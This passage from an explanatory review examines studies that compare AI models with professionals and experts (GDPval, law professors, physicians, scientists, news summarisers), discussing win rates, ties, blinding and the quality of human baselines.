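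Omar and colleagues later developed a version that doesn't need the same people to label every item. They replace one of three human labels with the model's and check whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. With standard instructions, newer and older models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best instructions for each model, the pass rate was 47%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets.

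This version has the same weakness as a non-inferiority test with poor judges. In simulations, a model that labelled items at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1 on the chance-corrected scale, though it never passed above that level. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which most of their own preference datasets did not reach.

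## How do models fare against professionals' finished work?

GDPval compares models with professionals at producing office files such as reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. OpenAI published it in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The resulting 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

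They then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in each occupation, accepting about one applicant in ten. The recruits had 14 years' experience on average, and they based the tasks on their own past work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable, which serves as the human baseline. Reviewers checked every task at least three times, and the writers revised them in response. This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, and the paper's win rates come from this public subset.

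In their ICLR slides, Patwardhan and colleagues show a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The concierge has to write a procedure for booking accommodation for members who are buying or building a home there. The procedure should be a professionally branded PDF, with screenshots, that colleagues can follow. One reference file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots, so the work is mostly turning this material into a clear and complete document.

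Patwardhan and colleagues give the average time for a public task as about seven hours in one place and nine and a half in another. A few very long tasks raise the average, and half of the tasks take five hours or less. The professionals estimated the times themselves, and reviewers checked their estimates.

Other professionals from the same occupation judged the work. They read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables by how well each fulfilled the request, and explained their choices in writing. A comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with about 45 seconds in the contracts study. Each model went through nine comparisons per task.

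The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't alter the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have worked out which deliverables came from models. They don't estimate how often this happened, so it's unclear how much it affected the results, or in which direction.

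### The first results

The researchers tested seven models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 did clearly worse, so the ranking at least doesn't look like a developer favouring its own product. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", but they corrected this to "just under half" for ICLR.

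They also report a "win rate" of 39.0% for GPT-5, defined as how often judges rated its work better than the professional's. That definition excludes ties, but the figure almost certainly includes them. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it reported that GPT-5 had won outright 35.5% of the time and had won or tied 38.8% of the time, and the 39.0% is much closer to the second rate.

### Scores since then

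Scores rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version behind its "expert level" claim, and said that expert human judges had made the comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, reached 74.1%, which matches the "roughly 74%" that Patwardhan and colleagues give for the top model in their ICLR slides. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83.0% in March 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% a month later.

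| Model | Date of score | Wins and ties | Wins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – |

The combined rate of wins and ties rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, with 14 points coming from outright wins and 18 from ties. Ties made up about 3% of GPT-5's comparisons and 21% of GPT-5.2's. That jump is surprisingly large, because in the public arenas that Tang and colleagues studied, ties depended much more on the question than on how evenly matched the contestants were. OpenAI doesn't explain the change in its announcement, but the judges may have had different instructions about ties.

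GPT-5.2's lead over the professionals doesn't depend on ties, though. Judges preferred its work in 49.8% of comparisons and the professional's in 29.1%. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score of 61.0%, close to what splitting the ties evenly would give and well above parity.

The 2026 scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 announcements don't state who judged the GDPval comparisons and give only the combined rate of wins and ties. If ties were as common as they were for GPT-5.2, splitting them evenly would lower GPT-5.5's score to about 74%, still far above parity. Differences of a point or two mean little in a test of 220 tasks. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored slightly below the cheaper standard versions. Other developers' models also scored well above 50% in OpenAI's April figures, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

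Some of the progress may be specific to this kind of work. OpenAI says it focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents when it developed GPT-5.4, and many GDPval tasks require those files. The public requests have also been available to every developer since 2025. A model that has become better at making spreadsheets is more useful to people who need them, but its GDPval score may have risen faster than its general ability at professional work.

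After April, OpenAI left the comparison with professionals out of at least two major launches. The evaluation tables in *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in July, instead list GDPval-AA, a leaderboard that gives models Elo ratings. The launch page for the company's next flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval score of any kind and lists other tests for professional work, such as AutomationBench and BrowseComp.

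OpenAI doesn't give a reason on either page. A likely one is that a model scoring 85% against a fixed set of professionals' work has little room left to improve. Replacing that work with a stronger model's would leave room for improvement again, but the score would no longer compare models with professionals. It would be surprising if GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.5 against the original baseline, but OpenAI's launch page doesn't provide the evidence to rule that out.

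### What raises and lowers the score

The first models' overall win rates hid large differences between kinds of task. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

Claude Opus 4.1 also did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led, though Patwardhan and colleagues describe win rates on plain text as low. Judges particularly liked Claude's document formatting and slide layouts. Claude's first place therefore came from formatted files, but formatting may not explain the difference, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work. The results also don't settle whether good formatting is part of quality or a distraction from it.

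Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The overall win rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If OpenAI had included more tasks that take several days, the same models would probably have scored lower.

The models also did worse when requests gave less detail. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the requests to be 42% as long on average, omitting details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5's win rate fell, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The professionals' deliverables presumably stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same omissions would have hurt a person's work. Professionals rated 89% of the public original requests as about as clear as they would expect in real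 work and only 3% as overspecified, so it isn't obvious that the originals were unrealistically detailed.

Giving GPT-5 more reasoning effort, which lets it work longer before answering, also raised its score by up to 6.1 points. A better prompt raised it by about five points. The prompt told GPT-5 to avoid unusual characters and unnecessary words, render every page or slide as an image, check the images for cut-off or overlapping text, and compare the deliverable with the request before submitting it. The black squares that GPT-5 had left in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The prompt may not account for all of these improvements, because in the same experiment GPT-5 also had more access to the web and produced four versions of each deliverable, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best.

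Five points is nearly half the distance from 39% to parity, so GPT-5's original score partly reflected careless mistakes that a page of instructions could fix, rather than a lack of professional knowledge. But GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons without these conspicuous flaws, so the judges must have been responding to more than appearance.

The judges' written reasons suggest what else influenced their judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the reasons into categories and reported each category as a share of all samples. For GPT-5, the most common problem was missing required content (5.4%), followed by broken formatting (5.1%). Factual errors accounted for 2.2%, and their share was no higher than 3.4% for any of the four models analyzed. The researchers conclude that factual errors are relatively rare.

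That conclusion needs some caution, because the analysis counts only errors that a judge noticed and mentioned. The categories also leave most of the losses unexplained. Together they cover about 18% of GPT-5's samples, while GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons.

### How serious the losses were

The severity ratings of GPT-5's losses are easier to interpret as shares of all its work. The second group of experts rated work "catastrophic" if using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. They rated it "bad" if it was unfit for use but not dangerous, for example because it was irrelevant or incoherent.

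GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the 29% of losses rated bad or catastrophic make up roughly 18% of all its work, and the 3% of losses rated catastrophic make up roughly 2%. If the work that won or tied was usable, then about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, far more than the 39% that won or tied. But a catastrophic mistake in one of every fifty deliverables would still be alarming in a hospital or a law firm. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such ratings for the professionals, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 made dangerous mistakes more often than they did.

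The second group looked only at GPT-5's losses, so it would be a mistake to count the 23% in which they preferred its work as wins. Doing so would raise GPT-5's score by about 14 points, to 53%, but judges who disagree as often as GDPval's would also have reversed some of its wins if they had rechecked those.

### From a win rate to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also used the win rate to estimate how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. In their simplest realistic scenario, the professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

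M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time it takes to review the result, H is the time the professional needs for the task, and w is the win rate. For GPT-5, H is 404 minutes, R is 109 minutes and w is 0.39. The model itself needs only about 4.5 minutes. The total comes to 360 minutes, so the professional finishes about 1.12 times as fast as without the model, even though GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast as a person.

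Reviewing a model's work takes so long that the model has to win more than about 28% of the time before using it is faster than working alone. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as experts on GDPval tasks. If it took one eleventh of their time and reviewing took as long as before, the same formula gives an overall speed-up of about 1.5 times.

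These estimates are rough and could be wrong in either direction. The formula treats every losing deliverable as worthless, although the experts rated about half of GPT-5's losses as usable. But it assumes that a professional can tell whether the model's work is good enough without seeing a finished human version, which GDPval's judges always had. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

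### Preference, quality and the job

GDPval strongly supports the claim that professionals like the models' work as much as they like other professionals' work. The first models did not reach this level, but from GPT-5.2 onwards the models' lead is too large to be explained by chance or by how ties are counted.

The evidence that the models' work is as good as the professionals' is weaker, but better than in most studies of this kind. The judges practised the occupation, had the reference files, spent over an hour on a comparison and had to justify their choices, so it is hard to see how they could have consistently preferred plainly worse work. They could more easily have missed mistakes that appear only when someone uses the work. One judge quoted by OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2's work "appears to have been done by a professional company with staff", but also mentioned minor errors that still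 needed correcting. The conclusion also depends on whether the professionals' deliverables were typical of their best work. With those reservations, the human-judged results are good evidence that GPT-5.2 could match professionals on these deliverables.

GDPval doesn't show that a model could do a professional's job, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't claim that it does. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and the model delivers its work once, without asking questions or responding to feedback. The test excludes physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. The researchers warn that others could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and say they did not intend the results to justify hiring or firing decisions.

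Models have done less well on tests of longer work. When GPT-5.4 came out, The Next Web (2026) contrasted its GDPval score with results on APEX-Agents, a test of longer professional tasks on which no model was yet close to professional reliability. OpenAI has since reported results on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long-running professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, scored 46.9% on this exam, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. These exam scores aren't win rates, and OpenAI gives no human score to compare them with. Still, GPT-5.5's results show that success at single deliverables doesn't guarantee success at a whole project.

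OpenAI's choice of occupations is another reason for caution. It counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by factors such as importance and frequency. Up to 40% of a job could therefore fall outside the test from the start. GPT-4o classified each task as either "manual/physical" or "digital/knowledge work". By this method, 81% of a registered nurse's work counted as digital. Much of a nurse's knowledge work consists of observing and talking to patients, which a nurse can't do by producing a file.

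## How do models fare against experts answering questions in their own field?

GDPval's professionals spent hours producing files. Other studies give experts the smaller task of answering a written question about their own subject. Another expert in the field can then read the model's answer and the human one in a few minutes and choose between them. Researchers have run such comparisons in law, medicine and science.

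### The law professors

In the contracts study by Salinas and colleagues, all sixteen professors taught from the same casebook. The researchers chose forty of the professors' questions, ten of each kind: summaries of a case or statute, explanations of a doctrine, hypothetical cases, and questions about the policy behind a rule. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, and later judged 150 to 200 comparisons.

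The two models won 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors on average, and their lead was almost the same for every kind of question. Gemini won 77.17% on questions about cases and statutes, where a good answer depends mostly on memory, and 74.24% on hypotheticals, which require legal reasoning about new facts. The professors wrote mostly from memory, so if better recall were the main reason the models won, their lead should have been clearly larger on cases and statutes.

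Access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM much either. When judges compared its answers with Gemini's, it won only about 40% of the time, and only 42% even when the casebook contained the answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training may already cover first-year contract law well enough, or that the rest of a casebook may make a model worse at using the relevant passage.

The professors' answers were flagged for harm more than three times as often as the models' answers. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, and the lowest was below either model's rate. The professor with the highest rate doesn't explain the gap, because the other fifteen still averaged about 10%, compared with 3.5% for the models.

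The researchers also tried to keep the answers similar in length. Besides the 90-word target, they gave the models a range of 50 to 108 words and allowed up to 155 if the question needed it. They based these limits on the professors' sample answers, not on the answers the models would compete with. The limits stopped the models from writing far more than the professors, but the two answers in a pair could still differ in length.

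### Did the judges share a standard?

Salinas and colleagues base their claim of a common professional standard on how often two professors agreed when they judged the same pair of answers.

They compared this figure with the lowest agreement they considered consistent with the votes, which they set at |1 − 2p| if a share p of the judges preferred Gemini's answer. Actual agreement tended to be well above this minimum, at about 77% on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrines and hypotheticals.

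This minimum is too easy to beat. With these formulas, agreement can never fall below it, even if every judge tosses a coin. Suppose four professors compare two answers and split two against two. Two of the six possible pairs of professors agree, so agreement is 33%, while the minimum is |1 − 2 × 0.5|, or zero.

A better benchmark is how often judges would agree if they favoured Gemini but otherwise chose at random. If each judge picks Gemini 76% of the time, two judges would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Agreement on three of the four kinds of question was at most a few percentage points higher than that. On policy questions it was 13 points higher, which is striking because these questions have the least settled answers. The agreement analysis is therefore decent evidence that judges share a standard on policy questions, but weak evidence that they do on the other kinds.

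The professors' own win rates are more convincing. Of the sixteen professors, one won about 3% of comparisons against the models and another about 51%, a difference far too large to be chance. If private taste had decided the votes, the professors should all have done about equally well, so the judges must have largely agreed about whose answers were weak.

Salinas and colleagues also considered whether better professors might see flaws in the models' answers that average ones miss. They found no clear sign that professors who wrote stronger answers judged differently from the rest, but sixteen judges are too few to reveal a modest difference.

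### How much of the lead comes from surface features?

A common standard might still be a common taste for a certain way of writing. To test this, the researchers measured seven features of each answer that a program can count without understanding the law: length, organisation, nuance, references to legal authority, confidence of tone, readability, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the differences between the two answers:

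log-odds that the judge prefers A = b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + … + b₇Δ₇

Each Δ is the difference between the answers on one feature, and each b shows how strongly that difference predicts the choice.

Length had the largest effect on which answer won. With the other features equal, being one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Being more readable by one standard deviation lowered the chance to about 43%, and using more teaching devices by the same margin lowered it to about 41%. Confidence, legal references, nuance and organisation made no measurable difference.

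The formula uses the surface features of each answer but not who wrote it, so the researchers could compare the models' actual win rates with the rates those features predicted. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest where the predicted win rate was lowest. This is good evidence that the models didn't win just by writing longer answers.

It doesn't show that the rest of their lead came from better legal content. The seven measures could miss other aspects of style, such as smoother sentences or fewer typing errors, and professors writing for three minutes probably left their answers somewhat unpolished. The formula could also understate the advantage in content. If a longer answer wins because it mentions an exception that the shorter one leaves out, the formula attributes that advantage to length. Salinas and colleagues warn against interpreting the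 estimates as causal.

### Hurried answers, volunteer judges and no students

For 14 of the 153 answers, the professors said they didn't teach the topic or had to look something up. Leaving these answers out hardly changed the results, so unfamiliar topics don't explain the professors' losses. Haste might explain them, because the professors had only about three minutes per answer.

The sixteen professors who volunteered were more likely than the sixty invited to have tenure and to teach at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools (38% compared with 22%). They also appear to be co-authors of the study, which lists exactly sixteen authors from outside Stanford, drawn from fourteen law schools, as the participants were. The judges knew they were comparing colleagues with language models. Blinding made it difficult for them to favour either side deliberately, but professors who volunteer for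 such a study may be unusually open to the way models write. Salinas and colleagues accept that they measured this group's standard, which other contracts professors may not share.

No students took part in the study, so the ABA Journal headline *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* goes beyond the evidence. Salinas and colleagues propose testing AI support in real courses, with students assigned to it at random. One reason to do so is that, in the regression, professors were less likely to choose answers that were easier to read or included questions for the student, and a first-year student might have chosen differently.

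### Physicians

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, five people without medical training rated 80.3% of answers from Med-PaLM, Google's first medical model, as helpful, compared with 91.1% of clinicians' answers. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, did much better with physicians as judges. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared its answers with physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer questions, such as whether incontinence can be cured.

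The physicians who wrote the human answers had no time limit and could use reference materials. These were better conditions than the law professors had, and probably better than those of the doctors in a well-known 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with replies on Reddit. The physicians knew they were writing for a lay reader rather than a particular patient. The judges came from a pool of fifteen physicians in the US, the UK and India, and none assessed their own answers. They compared each pair of answers on nine points and could call a tie on any of them, but did not choose the better answer overall.

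| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better reading comprehension? | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| could cause more severe harm? | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
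| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| is more biased towards a demographic group? | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

A lower figure is better on the last five points. Med-PaLM 2 did better than the physicians on every point except inaccurate or irrelevant content.

Length may explain part of this pattern. On a subset of 140 questions, the model's answers had a median length of 794 characters, compared with about 338 for the physicians'. A longer answer can cover more of the relevant facts, but it also has more room for mistakes and digressions. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. The judges may still have been right to reward length, because a patient may benefit from the additional information.

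Physicians also rated the answers to those 140 questions one at a time, and the gap almost disappeared. They rated 97.1% of the physicians' answers and 95.5% of the model's as unlikely to cause harm, and 92.1% and 91.7%, respectively, as consistent with medical consensus. The sample was too small to rule out modest differences. Surprisingly, judges called the physician's answer the more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of direct comparisons, even though nearly all the physicians' answers seemed safe on their own.

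Both results can be right. A judge who has to decide which of two safe answers is riskier may pick the one that leaves out a warning. Many such narrow wins would add up to a large lead.

Singhal and colleagues also asked about harm separately, which is informative because an overall preference may not track safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports 26,804 blinded preferences from clinicians alongside their ratings of the answers, and its subtitle calls preference "a poor proxy for clinical safety". It compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether physicians' answers are safer than models'.

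### Specialists and harder cases

The journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 study, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), added a small test against specialists. It used twenty questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford while caring for patients. Specialists in the relevant field and generalists each wrote answers, again with references and no time limit. Med-PaLM 2 could search the web.

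Specialist judges preferred the model's answers to the generalists' 65% of the time, while generalist judges liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. These results rank the model below specialists and at or above generalists, which is plausible but far from certain. Each of the twenty questions had one specialist judge, so the 65% represents 13 questions and has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If the ranking is right, a study that had recruited only generalists to write answers would have put the model at or above the level of physicians, and one that had recruited only specialists would have put it below.

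More recent systems have done well even against a very strong baseline. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases in which an expert physician discusses the possible diagnoses. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compares these discussions with ones by an AI system called CaBot. Internal medicine physicians scored both texts for each of 22 cases without knowing which was which. They consistently scored CaBot higher on the quality of its diagnoses, justifications and citations, and on how well it engaged a learner.

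Five of these physicians also guessed who had written each text. They were right only 26% of the time, while random guessing would have been right about half the time. They must have noticed some difference between the texts but often misread it. One of them said CaBot's text had "Human speech patterns" and the physician's had "AI speech patterns". If these judges were prejudiced against AI, that probably hurt the physicians more than CaBot.

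A recent study by Brodeur and colleagues, whose abstract appears on the research site Synapse, supports this. It compared a model with hundreds of physicians in five experiments on difficult cases, and compared the model's second opinions on real emergency-room patients with those of human experts. The model outperformed the physicians in every experiment, and the researchers called for trials in patient care. Med-PaLM 2's losses to specialists are therefore a poor guide to how newer models would do.

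### Scientists and the research literature

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that require reading several scientific papers. The system it introduced, also called OpenScholar, searches 45 million open-access papers and drafts an answer with citations. It then criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, and checks that its sources support its claims.

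Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered 108 questions, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. They worked in computer science, physics or biomedicine and had at least three years of research experience. They chose questions in their own areas, which should have helped them, and could search for papers but not use language models. Sixteen scientists compared the answers and could call a tie.

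When OpenScholar used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write its answers, the judges preferred them to the experts' 70% of the time. A version with a much smaller model, which the researchers had trained for the task, won 51%. Without OpenScholar's search for relevant papers, GPT-4o won only 32%, tied 14% and lost 54%.

GPT-4o's results without the search are also evidence that judges don't simply like polished machine writing. On a five-point scale, judges scored its organisation 0.4 points higher than the experts'. Its worst score relative to the experts was for coverage, which was 0.2 points lower, and judges found fewer of its answers useful. The smaller OpenScholar model won slightly more than half its comparisons, even though judges scored its organisation 0.3 points lower than the experts'.

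OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the experts'. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions, and 424 for the experts. The researchers attribute OpenScholar's advantage mainly to the breadth and depth of its answers. That is probably right, but an answer that covers more papers is nearly always longer, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the extra material and how much from a preference for longer answers.

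The headline describes the system as outperforming PhDs, although some of the writers were still students. According to Nature Asia (2026), however, the researchers emphasise that systems based on language models cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

### What recurs across the fields

In medicine and science, the winning answers were much longer than the experts' and covered more. In law, length was the best predictor of a win even though the researchers had limited it. The physicians wrote only about 340 characters, roughly a short paragraph, even though they had as much time as they wanted. They may have left out what they thought a patient didn't need. A judge comparing that paragraph with a fuller answer can easily see what was left out, but may find it harder to tell whether the patient needed it.

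The choice of expert also matters. The best law professor did far better than most colleagues, and specialists did better against Med-PaLM 2 than generalists did. But CaBot's results show that there isn't always an expert who can beat the model.

All these comparisons also score a finished text. Singhal and colleagues point out that whether a set of symptoms is worrying can depend on the person's medical history, so it may be better to ask for more information than to list every possible cause. In their comparison, neither the physician nor the model could get a reply from the patient.

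## How good were the human answers?

A win rate can show that a model has reached expert level only if the human answers reflect what experts can do. Experts sometimes write poor answers for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, such as lack of time, and a model can beat those answers without matching the experts.

### What makes a human baseline weak

Some of the human writers aren't experts in the task, like the people who summarised their own Reddit posts. Experts may have only a few minutes, as the contracts professors did, or be paid too little to make an effort worthwhile. Researchers may ask them not to look anything up. A person often hands in a first draft, while a model can write dozens and submit the most promising one. The writers may have had different instructions from the model, or none, so they may not have been trying to do what the judges reward. If a study collects only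 one human answer per task, a single careless answer represents the whole profession on that task. GDPval, with its seven-hour tasks, avoids some of these problems.

Tests with answer keys have had similar problems. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. For one test, the people who set the human score earned $3.60 an hour. For another, they answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number the systems had to answer. Instructions for SQuAD, a separate reading comprehension test, advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues argue that such conditions held people back and made the comparison unfair.

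The conditions under which people answer can have a large effect on how good their answers are. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people questions about images under four sets of conditions. In the hardest, people saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and their accuracy was 66.9%. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, and their accuracy was 81.0%. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the hardest condition, but only 6 beat those in the easiest. The questions had correct answers, so the difference did not depend on judges' taste.

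Readers often can't tell which conditions applied. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for participants.

### News summaries

For years, researchers tested summarisation on two large collections of news articles with human-written "reference" summaries. The references were the bullet points accompanying CNN and Daily Mail articles online in one collection, and the bold opening sentences of BBC articles in the other. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to rate these references alongside summaries by ten language models, all now obsolete. The workers rated the references below most of the automatic systems' summaries.

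The BBC references did especially badly, as raters judged them faithful to the article only 37% of the time. This may be partly because the collection uses each article's bold sentence as the summary and removes it from the article, so any fact that appeared only in that sentence would look invented.

Zhang and colleagues then commissioned better summaries from six freelance writers on Upwork, choosing those who did best on five trial articles. The writers received $4 for each summary, which was about 50 words long and took 12 to 15 minutes to write. The table compares their summaries with the references and with those of the best model, a version of InstructGPT.

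| Summaries | Rated faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References from the two collections | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Best model | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model looks much better than people at summarising the news when compared with the references, but about equal to them when compared with the freelancers. The researchers confirmed this with a blinded comparison of 100 pairs of summaries, after adjusting the model's instructions so that both sides averaged just over 50 words. Overall, six judges preferred the two sides equally often.

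That tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Some consistently preferred the model's summaries and others the writers', so the tie may simply reflect the six judges' mix of tastes. The improvement in the human summaries is much clearer. Most of the model's apparent lead disappeared when the writers were given a modest fee and fifteen minutes.

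### Volunteer physicians on Reddit

The best-known comparison with doctors is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It used 195 existing exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators verify their credentials. The researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which had come out a few weeks earlier. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told which was which, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

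ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and asked whether they might go blind. The physician's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, for how long, and which symptoms needed immediate attention. All three judges understandably preferred ChatGPT's answer, but the physician surely knew how to rinse an eye and could have written the longer answer.

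The judges rated 27.2% of the physicians' answers as less than acceptable, compared with 2.6% of ChatGPT's. The physicians' rate seems too high to reflect their written advice in general. It is more likely that unpaid volunteers writing to strangers on a forum often don't try very hard.

ChatGPT's win rate fell to 71.4% against physicians' answers that were longer than the median, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. An answer needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT would win if both answers were the same length. They also don't isolate the effect of length, since a physician who writes more has probably also thought more about the question.

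Several specialists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* criticised the baseline. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute expected that answers from real care settings would have led to a different result. James Davenport of the University of Bath pointed out that the doctors knew they were writing in public. He added that, at least in the published examples, they made no attempt to be empathetic, even though the judges were asked to rate empathy. He also thought length and style made it obvious which answers came from ChatGPT.

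Nello Cristianini, also at Bath, defended the comparison as fair for the specific situation of answering a question online with no other information about the patient. That seems right, but the situation is narrow. Cristianini added that exchanging text is the natural setting for a language model but not for a doctor.

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) later addressed the difference in length in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*. They told three chatbots to answer 200 cancer questions from the same forum in about 125 words each, the physicians' average. GPT-4's answers averaged 140 words. Cancer specialists still scored them higher than the physicians' answers on overall quality (3.52 against 3.00 out of 5) and medical accuracy (3.57 against 3.16), so ChatGPT's win in the earlier study probably wasn't due to length alone. But these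 physicians were also volunteers on a forum, and Chen and colleagues suspect that their effort varied.

### When the doctors' answers are better

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, judges compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease and preferred ChatGPT's in only 48.4% of 1,578 evaluations. The paper's ratings can be compared with those from the Reddit study.

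| | Reddit questions | Bowel disease questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers rated good or very good | 78.5% | 76% |
| Doctors' answers rated good or very good | 22.1% | 69.4% |
| ChatGPT's win rate | 78.6% | 48.4% |

ChatGPT's ratings are almost the same in the two studies, while the doctors' are three times as high in the second. We would expect this pattern if the win rates differed mostly because the doctors' answers were better in the second study. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the studies had different judges and questions.

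Studies that used replies from actual medical practice also found a smaller advantage for AI, at least in content. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians rated AI drafts similar to colleagues' real replies in information quality and better in style. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* reports that GPT's replies were more empathetic and readable than real ones but not significantly more accurate or relevant.

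*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in real-world counselling about medicines. But the judges recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases, so prejudice against AI could have contributed to the physicians' win.

### Giving people every chance to win

If the models won only because the human answers were weak, they should lose to people with enough skill, preparation and motivation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this more thoroughly than any of the studies above, although they measured persuasion instead of asking people which of two answers was better. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured how much further these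 participants' opinions moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

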